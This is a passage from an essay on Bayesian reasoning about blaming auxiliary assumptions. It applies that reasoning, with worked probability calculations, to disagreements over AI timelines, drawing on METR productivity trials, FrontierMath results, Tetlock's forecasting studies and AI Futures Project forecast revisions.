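| 1 | 0.783 | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.746 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.365 | 0.627 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.490 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.870 |

The theory drops below even odds after three failures if r is 1, after four if r is 1/2, and after 75 if r is 1/50. The result for r = 1 is easy to see without the formula. To keep the theory after three failures, someone has to believe that all three auxiliaries were false. Each had a 0.4 chance of being false, so the chance that all three were is 0.4³, or 0.064. Each excuse can be plausible when she makes it even if all of them together are very improbable.

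Someone who starts out more confident in the core hypothesis doesn't keep believing it for much longer. Someone who starts at 0.99 drops below even odds after six failures if r is 1, and after 156 if r is 1/50. The reliability of the auxiliaries matters more. If each auxiliary has a prior of 0.95, someone who starts at 0.9 drops below even odds after one failure if r is 1, and after seven if r is 1/50.

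The figure of 75 also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, that r stays at 1/50 throughout. In Dorling's lunar example r was low because only 2% of the probability of ¬h belonged to rivals that could have produced the observed acceleration. That can stay true through a series of failures only if each one favours a different small group of rivals. Suppose instead that the same 2% could explain every failure. With Dorling's likelihoods, each failure is 2.5 times as probable on those rivals as on h, and as probable on the remaining rivals as on h. After n failures the odds on h are:

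0.9 / (0.098 + 0.002 × 2.5ⁿ)

For one failure this gives 8.74, the same as before. But the last term grows quickly, and the theory drops below even odds after seven failures. By then, a rival that began with a probability of 0.002 is more probable than the theory.

Someone defending a theory that has survived many small anomalies should ask whether the anomalies have anything in common. If a single alternative would have made them all likely, she can't treat each as a separate minor difficulty, even if that alternative initially seemed too unlikely to consider.

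### Blaming the same auxiliary every time

The calculation changes if every prediction relies on the same auxiliary. The student who boiled the liquid in her bottle might use one thermometer for all her experiments and blame it whenever a reading contradicts her hypothesis.

With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, and r at 1, the first failure lowers the probability of h to 0.783 and that of a to 0.130. Further failures of the same kind change neither probability, because the first has already ruled out the combination of h and a, and each later one is equally probable on each of the three remaining combinations.

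This protection weakens if the rivals explain each result better than a faulty thermometer does. With r at 2, each failure adds to the evidence for the rivals, and the probability of h drops below one half after the third. A separate test of the auxiliary can also sharply lower the probability of h. If the thermometer passes the check in melting ice after any number of failures with r at 1, the odds on its accuracy are multiplied by 19, and the probability of h falls from 0.783 to 0.23.

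Even if no such test is possible, blaming a shared auxiliary reduces the support h can gain from later successes. Suppose a new experiment is sure to give a particular result if h and a are both true, and has a 0.1 probability of giving it otherwise. Before any failure, that result would have multiplied the odds on h by 6.4. Once a failed prediction has ruled out the combination of h and a, the result has a probability of 0.1 whether h is true or false, so the multiplier is 1. Similarly, if the student has decided that her thermometer is broken, she can't count a later reading of 100 as evidence that her water is pure.

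To keep a theory testable, a defender who blames an auxiliary has to replace it with something definite, as Adams and Leverrier did. Once they added Neptune, Newton's theory again made exact predictions about Uranus, which could support the theory or fail. A defender who says only that some auxiliary must have been wrong keeps most of her confidence in the core hypothesis but has almost no predictions left to test it with.

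### Why nobody can plan to gain from success and lose nothing from failure

It might seem that a careful defender could have it both ways, by counting successes for her theory and blaming the auxiliary for failures. The rules of probability exclude this. Let s be the success of a prediction. Before the test:

P(h) = P(h | s)P(s) + P(h | ¬s)P(¬s)

The first product on the right is the probability that h is true and the prediction succeeds, and the second is the probability that h is true and the prediction fails. These are the only ways h can be true, so the products add up to P(h). Her prior must therefore equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is.

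Dorling's numbers for the moon satisfy the rule. An astronomer with priors of 0.9 and 0.6 gives the prediction a 0.56 chance of success. A success would raise Newton's theory to 0.996, and learning only that the prediction had failed would lower it to about 0.777. The average is:

0.56 × 0.996 + 0.44 × 0.777 ≈ 0.9

The gain and the loss need not be the same size. If she gives a bold prediction only a 0.05 chance of success, and a success would raise h from 0.9 to 0.99, then a failure should lower h only to about 0.895. A theory can therefore go through many failures at little cost and recover with one success, as Dorling described. But each of those failures has to cost something. If a success would raise her probability for h, a failure must lower it, and the size of the fall follows from what she has already said:

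P(h | ¬s) = [P(h) − P(s)P(h | s)] / P(¬s)

Suppose a scientist gives the core hypothesis h a probability of 0.7, thinks a prediction has an even chance of success, and says that a success would raise her probability for h to 0.8. She must then lower it to 0.6 if the prediction fails. If she insists that a failure would leave it at 0.7 because the auxiliary would obviously be to blame, she must accept that a success would also leave it at 0.7.

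She might answer that she thought of a new explanation only after the failure. That can be a good reason to revise a likelihood, as it was for anyone who had overlooked the tides. But if she has found a new explanation after each of her last five failures, she can predict that she will find one after the next. She should then allow for this before the test, which will also reduce what she can claim from a success.

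## How far strong priors let AI timeline camps discount a contrary result

People who argue about when AI will match humans at most cognitive work fall roughly into two camps. The short camp expects it within years, because AI has improved quickly on tests and they expect this to continue, partly because AI now helps with AI research. The long camp expects it to take decades, because they think real work depends on things most tests leave out, such as reliability and knowledge that nobody has written down. Neither view predicts much without further assumptions, so both camps can blame those assumptions when a result contradicts their predictions.

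Let h be "AI will match humans at most cognitive work by 2035". Let a be "benchmark gains carry over to real work", where a benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Let e be a field result in which AI with high benchmark scores helps people little in their jobs. To keep the arithmetic simple, I use invented numbers. The short-timeline camp gives h a probability of 0.9, and the long-timeline camp gives it 0.2. Both camps set the probability of a at 0.6 and treat it as independent of h.

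If h and a are both true, e would be surprising, so give it a likelihood of 0.1. The likelihood isn't 0 because one study can mislead, or come too early. If a is false, benchmark scores say little about usefulness, so e has a likelihood of 0.6 whether or not h is true. If a is true and h is false, AI is improving too slowly to have much to carry over yet, and e again gets 0.6. Then:

P(e | h) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.3

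P(e | ¬h) = 0.6

The odds multiplier for h is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| | Short camp | Long camp |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of h before | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Odds on h before | 9 | 0.25 |
| Odds on h after | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Probability of h after | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Probability of a before | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a after | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The result is meaningful evidence against the core hypothesis *h*, and both camps must halve their odds on it. Neither changes sides, however, and a member of the short camp can reasonably go on believing *h*. She blames the auxiliary assumption *a* much more than the long camp does, because the long camp already expected disappointing results.

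To lose less, the short camp would have to start with less trust in a. The result multiplies the odds on h by 1 − (5/6) × P(a), so a camp keeps at least 90% of its odds only if its prior P(a) was 0.12 or less. It can't adopt that figure after seeing the result, because the calculation already accounts for the blame that falls on a. Starting with less trust in a would also have reduced the camp's gain from a favourable result, which would have multiplied its odds by 1 + 1.25 × P(a).

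| P(a) beforehand | Multiplier for h if the result is disappointing | If it is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.13 |

Someone whose trust in a was 0.12 would have raised the odds on her view by only 15% after a favourable result. If she has been treating successful uses of AI as strong evidence for her view, her trust in a was higher than 0.12, and a failure should lower her odds more than it would at that level.

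### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known result against short timelines came from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

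The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which averaged about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. They completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best systems available in early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. A group of 34 economists had forecast a 39% cut, and 54 machine learning experts had forecast 38%. Even after the trial, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

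The forecasters recorded these expectations before the result, but their forecasts were about completion times. None of them said what a slowdown would imply for 2035, so nobody had tied a timeline to the trial's outcome. The forecasts also don't show that only the short-timeline camp was surprised. An outright slowdown was improbable on almost anyone's view, and its effect on h depends on how much more improbable it was on one view than on the other.

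A defender of short timelines can blame the assumption that these programmers and projects were typical. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their own code, the size of the projects, and AI's unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits the idea that AI helps people least when they already know what to do.

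Other explanations for the slowdown had less support. The programmers mostly used the best models of the time, and those who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, so neither outdated models nor lack of practice is an obvious explanation. All of these comparisons split a small trial into smaller groups, and the researchers treat them as only suggestive.

Some of the explanations that did well should worry the short camp, though. They include that AI is unreliable and that it misses unwritten knowledge about a project, which the long camp says about real work in general. A defender of short timelines who blames the slowdown on these problems agrees with the long camp about what holds AI back, and also has to claim that the problems will be fixed by 2035.

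The same paper also gives a hint about *a* itself. In preliminary work, AI systems working alone on such tasks often got the core of the code right but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes, even though the project's maintainers would send them back.

### The follow-up with newer AI

The simplest excuse is that the trial came too early. AI in the first half of 2025 may have been not quite good enough to help these programmers, and a trial a year later might have found that it did help.

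To find out, METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither interval rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

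*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) recalculates the effect under assumptions chosen to favor large gains, and gets a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. This gives the excuse about timing some support, but even this estimate is well below the 38% or 39% that experts had forecast for the tools of early 2025.

### Whether faster coding produces more that anyone wants

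Even a clear speedup would establish only part of *a*, because programmers might complete tasks faster without producing more finished software, or might produce more software that few people use.

Studies that count output can miss this. Becker and colleagues describe earlier field studies in which AI raised the amount of code written, or the number of changes submitted, by 14% to 51%. But programmers can write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. In METR's own trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, even though the tasks took them longer.

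METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks that have become easier but matter less. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that she would never have bothered to make without AI.

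The survey is weak evidence for any particular number. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's earlier trial had shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

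In the calculation above, the 0.6 for a should be the product of two probabilities. Someone might give 0.8 to the claim that higher benchmark scores make real tasks faster, and 0.75 to the claim that, if so, people get correspondingly more valuable work done. A member of the short camp who answers the 2025 trial by pointing out that programmers are faster now has defended only the first claim.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

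The result hardest to reconcile with long timelines came from mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4, its hardest part, consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* (2025), which invited mathematicians to help write Tier 4, asked for problems "resistant to foreseeable AI".

The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems did not stay unsolved for long. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI solved three of the 48 problems, or about 6%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. Later that month, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

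The correction makes the early and late scores hard to compare exactly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so an AI that answered everything correctly might have scored as little as 62% on the old set. But errors on that scale can't account for a rise from 6% to 97.6%. Epoch keeps 41 of the remaining 43 problems private, and 97.6% is 40 of those 41.

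Before the result, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, put the chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year at only 4% in February 2026, and still at 4% in May (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). The market was to settle on the updated problems if Epoch released any, but some traders may have expected uncorrected errors to keep the score down, so the 4% is not a pure estimate of what AI could do. The bet was also only about a score and, as with METR's trial, nobody had staked a timeline on the outcome.

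The long camp could blame the auxiliary assumption that the AI hadn't seen the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself, so they can be used to test for a leak. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the reverse of what a leak would produce. Astra's score is still harder to explain this way. Even if all seven problems Epoch removed were from the hidden 20, at least 13 hidden ones would remain, and Astra initially missed only one problem in the whole set.

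The more important auxiliary is *a*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, takes this line about Astra's other mathematical results. In *Two critical updates re*, he writes that Astra's ability on open-ended real-world problems "very much remains to be seen". He also complains that OpenAI announced which open problems its AI had solved but not which it had tried and failed to solve.

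One later result bears on whether the gains carry over to mathematical research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. This shows a large gap between Tier 4 and open research, but it isn't strong evidence against *a*. Specialists can solve Tier 4 problems in hours or days, whereas nobody had solved any of the Erdős problems, so a low score was likely even if *a* is true.

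Then in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI it has not made public. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems, the kind of denominator Marcus had asked for. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI has withdrawn three that had no machine-checked proof. If most of the rest hold up, it will be hard to maintain that success on Tier 4 had nothing to do with research mathematics. A sceptic could argue instead that mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, tells us little about law or management, a claim that neither the Tier 4 result nor the manuscripts test.

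### Why neither camp has Newton's protection

The timeline dispute is much closer to the social-science cases that Dorling contrasted with Newton's theory, because each camp can readily explain a result that counts against the other. The long-timeline camp has said for years that tests leave out what makes work hard, so it can explain why AI might help skilled programmers less than its scores suggest. If AI solves research-level problems long before most people expected, the short-timeline camp can point to its claim that people underestimate the pace of progress.

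Suppose the long camp had also expected good field results if benchmark gains carry over, so that e had a likelihood of 0.1 on ¬h and a, instead of 0.6. Then e would have been equally probable on h and on ¬h, so both camps would have kept their odds on h. They would have lowered the probability of a from 0.6 to 0.2. The short camp's defence of h after a bad field result often sounds as if both camps had expected good results, but the long camp had not.

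But having an explanation ready for a result is not the same as having predicted it. The experts who forecast large time savings for METR's trial presumably included people with long timelines. So the long-timeline camp can claim to have been less surprised that AI slowed programmers down, but not to have expected it.

Both camps blame the same auxiliary, which limits them both. The short camp says that METR's trial doesn't show how far benchmark gains will carry over, and the long camp says that Tier 4 scores don't carry over. Suppose a benchmark surge f, like the one on Tier 4, has a likelihood of 0.05 if a is true and h is false, because real ability would then have to be growing much faster than the long camp thinks. Its likelihood is 0.3 under each of the other three combinations of a and h. If P(a) is 0.6, f doubles the odds on h. The long camp's probability for h rises from 0.2 to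 0.33, and its probability for a falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

| P(a) beforehand | Multiplier for h from the bad field result | From the benchmark surge | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The two results cancel exactly only because of the likelihoods I have given them. More generally, the more someone trusts a, the more seriously she has to take both results. If she distrusts a, she can largely ignore the bad field result, but she has to largely ignore the benchmark surge too.

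People can easily miss this if they hear about the results a year apart. Suppose a member of the short camp uses 0.12 for a when she reads about the trial and 0.6 when she reads about Tier 4. Her odds on h rise from 9 to 16.2, which moves her probability from 0.9 to 0.94. A member of the long camp who does the reverse moves from a probability of 0.2 to 0.12. Each calculation looks reasonable, but together they more than triple the ratio between the two people's odds, using evidence that should have left both where they started.

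The two results should have lowered both camps' trust in benchmarks. If both start with P(a) = 0.6 and use it consistently, both end with P(a) = 0.2. Another surge of the same kind would then multiply the odds on h by 1.2 instead of 2.

### How weakly one result may bear on 2035

The best case for discounting a contrary result, such as a 2025 study of AI, is that it may provide little evidence about 2035. Someone who expected human-level AI by 2035 need not have expected much from the tools of early 2025, since AI had plenty of time to go from slowing programmers down to outperforming them. This argument doesn't rely on a high prior or require blaming the core hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption.

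If the likelihood of e on h and a is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the rest of the first calculation is unchanged, the odds on h are multiplied by 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. The probability of h falls from 0.9 to 0.89 in the short camp and from 0.2 to 0.18 in the long camp. The probability of a also falls only slightly, to 0.56 in the short camp and 0.59 in the long camp. For METR's trial, this seems more accurate than halving the odds, especially now that the follow-up points the other way.

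Forecasts give some support to the idea that near-term results will do little to distinguish the camps. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Yet when asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, the two groups gave similar answers of 3.5 hours and 3 hours. Seeing either result would do little to show which group is right about the later date.

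AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which 413 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Those who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. This is a fairly weak comparison of timeline camps. The median date among all participants was 2030, so the "later" group may have included few people who expected it to take decades, and people can get similar overall scores with different forecasts on particular questions.

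Like distrusting a, this defence also limits how much a favourable result can support h. With these numbers, a favourable field result would have multiplied the odds on h by 0.46/0.4 = 1.15, the same factor as for the person who kept 90% of her odds by putting a at 0.12. If METR's slowdown was almost no evidence about 2035, a speedup of ordinary size would have been almost no evidence either. Ten such unfavourable results, each involving a different auxiliary, would still cut the odds by about 65%.

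A camp can discount a failed prediction and still treat a success as strong evidence if the success would be very surprising on the other view. Suppose the long camp gave the Tier 4 surge a 5% chance and the short camp gave it 15%. The surge then triples the odds on h, while its failure would have multiplied them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. A member of the short camp could consistently have said that a high score would be strong evidence for her view and a low one only slight evidence against it, but she would have had to say so before September 2026. The Manifold prices show that most traders thought a score above 90% very unlikely, but they don't show that the short camp thought it three times as likely as the long camp did.

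### When different trust in the auxiliary drives the camps apart

So far both camps have used the same value for a, but often they won't, since doubts about benchmarks are part of the reason for having long timelines. Suppose the short camp sets a at 0.12 and the long camp sets it at 0.9. The disappointing field result then lowers the short camp's probability for the core hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.89 and the long camp's from 0.2 to 0.06, which widens the gap between them. If the two values of a were swapped, the short camp would fall to 0.69 and the long camp to 0.18, narrowing the gap.

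The camps can also move in opposite directions. This requires a result that counts for h if a is true and against h if a is false. A sceptic might see the Tier 4 surge in this way. If benchmarks don't track real ability, she might say, then companies will work hardest on benchmark scores when their products have stopped improving, because they need something to show investors. So if a is false, she gives the surge a likelihood of 0.2 on h and 0.3 on ¬h. The other likelihoods stay at 0.3 on h and a, and 0.05 on ¬h and a. The multiplier for h is then:

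[0.2 + 0.1 × P(a)] / [0.3 − 0.25 × P(a)]

The score raises the probability of h if P(a) is above about 0.29 and lowers it if P(a) is below that. If the short-timeline camp sets P(a) at 0.8, its probability for h rises from 0.9 to 0.96. If the long-timeline camp sets P(a) at 0.1, its probability for h falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The camps agree about every likelihood and both follow Bayes' rule, yet the same score makes each more confident that the other is wrong.

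Real sceptics are entitled to this only if companies chase scores harder when progress stalls. That is possible, but companies also have good reason to chase them when progress is fast. If the two likelihoods were equal, the surge could never count against h, and the long camp could at most ignore it.

A separate test of a would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about the score. Suppose the test's outcome depends only on a, and a favourable result is ten times as likely if a is true as if it is false. A favourable result would raise the long camp's probability for a from 0.1 to 0.53. The Tier 4 surge would then count in favour of h for both camps, and the long camp's probability for h would end at 0.27 instead of 0.16. An unfavourable result, ten times as likely if a is false, would lower the short camp's probability for a from 0.8 to 0.29. The Tier 4 surge would then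 leave that camp's probability for h at 0.9.

The nearest thing to such a test is a randomized trial of current AI on ordinary work that measures what people finish and how much it is worth. METR's experience suggests that these trials are getting harder to run, because the people who rely on AI most are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop programmers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but would also make the trial more like a benchmark.

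## Whether forecasters revise as much as their own assumptions require

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts change their minds as much as Bayes' rule requires. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists in politics to forecast events in their field. He also asked how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work, and how probable each outcome would be under that account and under its main rival. The answers gave him a prior and two likelihoods for each expert. Once the outcome was known, he could calculate how confident each expert should now be and compare that with the confidence they reported.

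Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.8 to h, the view that a certain regime is too weak to last. She thinks the regime has a 0.3 chance of surviving the next five years if h is true and a 0.9 chance if h is false. The regime survives, so her odds on h should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.9, or about 1.33, which is a probability of 0.57. If she now says 0.75, she has made only about a fifth of the change her own numbers require.

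Experts whose forecasts had failed tended to revise less than their own assumptions required, and some kinds of thinker did so more than others. Borrowing labels from Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished *hedgehogs*, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from *foxes*, who know many small things and distrust grand ideas. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes were more willing to change their minds after a surprise and more likely to remember their mistakes. They also did better on calibration (whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether someone gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't).

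Tetlock's comparison tests whether experts revise their views consistently with the likelihoods they first gave, not whether they are right about politics. An expert who won't revise her view may be stubborn, or she may have realized that her likelihood of 0.3 was a careless answer. Correcting it is fair, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if her corrections always favour her own view.

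### Which defences blame an auxiliary

Tetlock also catalogued the defences that experts offered. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists three of them in its summary of the book: the expert got the timing wrong, the predicted event almost happened, or the expert had bad luck.

An expert who says she was "off on timing" is blaming an auxiliary assumption, a, that five years was long enough for the regime's weakness to bring it down. If she thought a weak regime would certainly fall when a was true and certainly survive when it was false, her 0.3 was her probability that a was false, so the calculation already allows for a mistake about timing. To justify a probability of 0.75 for h afterwards, she would have had to put the chance of that mistake at about 0.68, and then she was hardly predicting a collapse within five years. She can truthfully say that *if* h is right, she was wrong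 only about the timing, but this assumes h and so is no evidence for it.

An expert who says her prediction nearly came true usually blames the auxiliary assumption that no accident would intervene. She may also have new evidence. If plotters seized the palace and lost it only because one regiment arrived early, she has learned more than that the regime survived. A coup that nearly succeeds may be more probable under a weak regime than under a strong one, in which case it supports h. But she needs evidence, independent of her belief that the regime was weak, that the coup nearly succeeded.

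A forecaster who attributes a failed prediction to bad luck claims that the hypothesis h and the auxiliary assumption a were both true and that something improbable happened anyway. If she gives each of her forecasts a 90% probability, she should expect one in ten to fail. If three in ten fail, luck is a poor explanation.

Tetlock accepted that such defences are sometimes right. Near misses and delays do happen, and a theory can be right about where a country is heading without predicting well when it will get there. He was suspicious because experts used these defences after a failure but seldom asked whether a success had been a close call or good luck.

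Tetlock also gave hedgehogs some credit. When John Cochrane defended them in 2011, Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the 2005 book and a later symposium had already considered each of his defences. According to Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, hedgehogs occasionally get the most remote predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But they also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. So there is some value in having a few forecasters who don't give up after the first missed date, but little reason to believe any particular one.

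### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has an unusually full record of its forecasts because its members publish their dates and reasons several times a year. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. If 2027 passed without these events, that would therefore not by itself have contradicted any author's median.

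The group has forecast several milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* is the equivalent for AI research as a whole.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
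| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts cover different milestones, so the two automated-coder forecasts can be compared only with each other, and the same is true of Kokotajlo's two dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo attributed his early move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work. In terms of the two-camp calculation, he lowered his trust in the auxiliary.

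In the spring of 2026 they moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. Most concern METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. METR had released a new version of the measure, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

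This last change revises the auxiliary assumption that connects a score on METR's tasks to the automation of programming. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that is a little over six months, or roughly a third of the shift, though this is only approximate because the group's model isn't a plain doubling trend. The group also used Opus 4.6 twice, as a new point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. That is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its measured horizon indicated, but a critic could fairly ask for evidence that it was.

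By August, AI Futures Project had two more ways to estimate the date: extrapolating revenue and extrapolating *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. The team admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would have been.

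The same update made all the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A late arrival will no longer count against the forecasts if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Lifland and Kokotajlo had good reason to separate how fast AI can progress from whether anyone will slow it down, but the change takes an auxiliary assumption that might have failed, that no one would deliberately slow AI down, and makes it a condition of the forecasts.

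### A result the model had nearly ruled out

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. They all now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

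In one method, the forecasters kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and 0, so it gives the revision that the model itself requires. The remaining futures had a median of February 2027. Requiring them also to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

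But a result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose the team had been 90% confident that the model was roughly right, and that the result had a 20% chance if it was wrong. The odds on the model would fall from 9 to at most 9 × 0.04/0.2 = 1.8, a probability of 0.64, leaving at least a one-in-three chance that the February date came from a faulty model. Lifland and colleagues faced Duhem's problem when they looked for the faulty assumption among the model's parameters and structure, and they came to no strong conclusion.

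The observation is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders who update on the 1.7 estimate therefore rely on an auxiliary assumption that few of them can check.

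Some people barely revised their views, for a different reason. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic's own document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. He had already made his large revisions and made only minor ones now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he tells those who were shocked that they should have revised their views months before. Anyone who expected METR to find roughly this should have changed her view before the report came out. A small revision after a strong result may therefore mean that someone is ignoring the result or that she expected it.

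### How AI 2027 has fared

The group also grades its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group had raised the estimate to 70–90%.

The results were uneven. In the scenario, AI reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the authors' original graph contained an error and didn't match their model. Overall progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, the Chinese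 government consolidates the country's AI projects, which apparently hasn't happened.

A pace multiplier puts a number on the "off on timing" defence. It changes the speed of the scenario but keeps the sequence of events. This improves on the usual excuse because anyone can check the number against the next year's events, whereas the claim that things are still "roughly on track" is more a matter of judgement.

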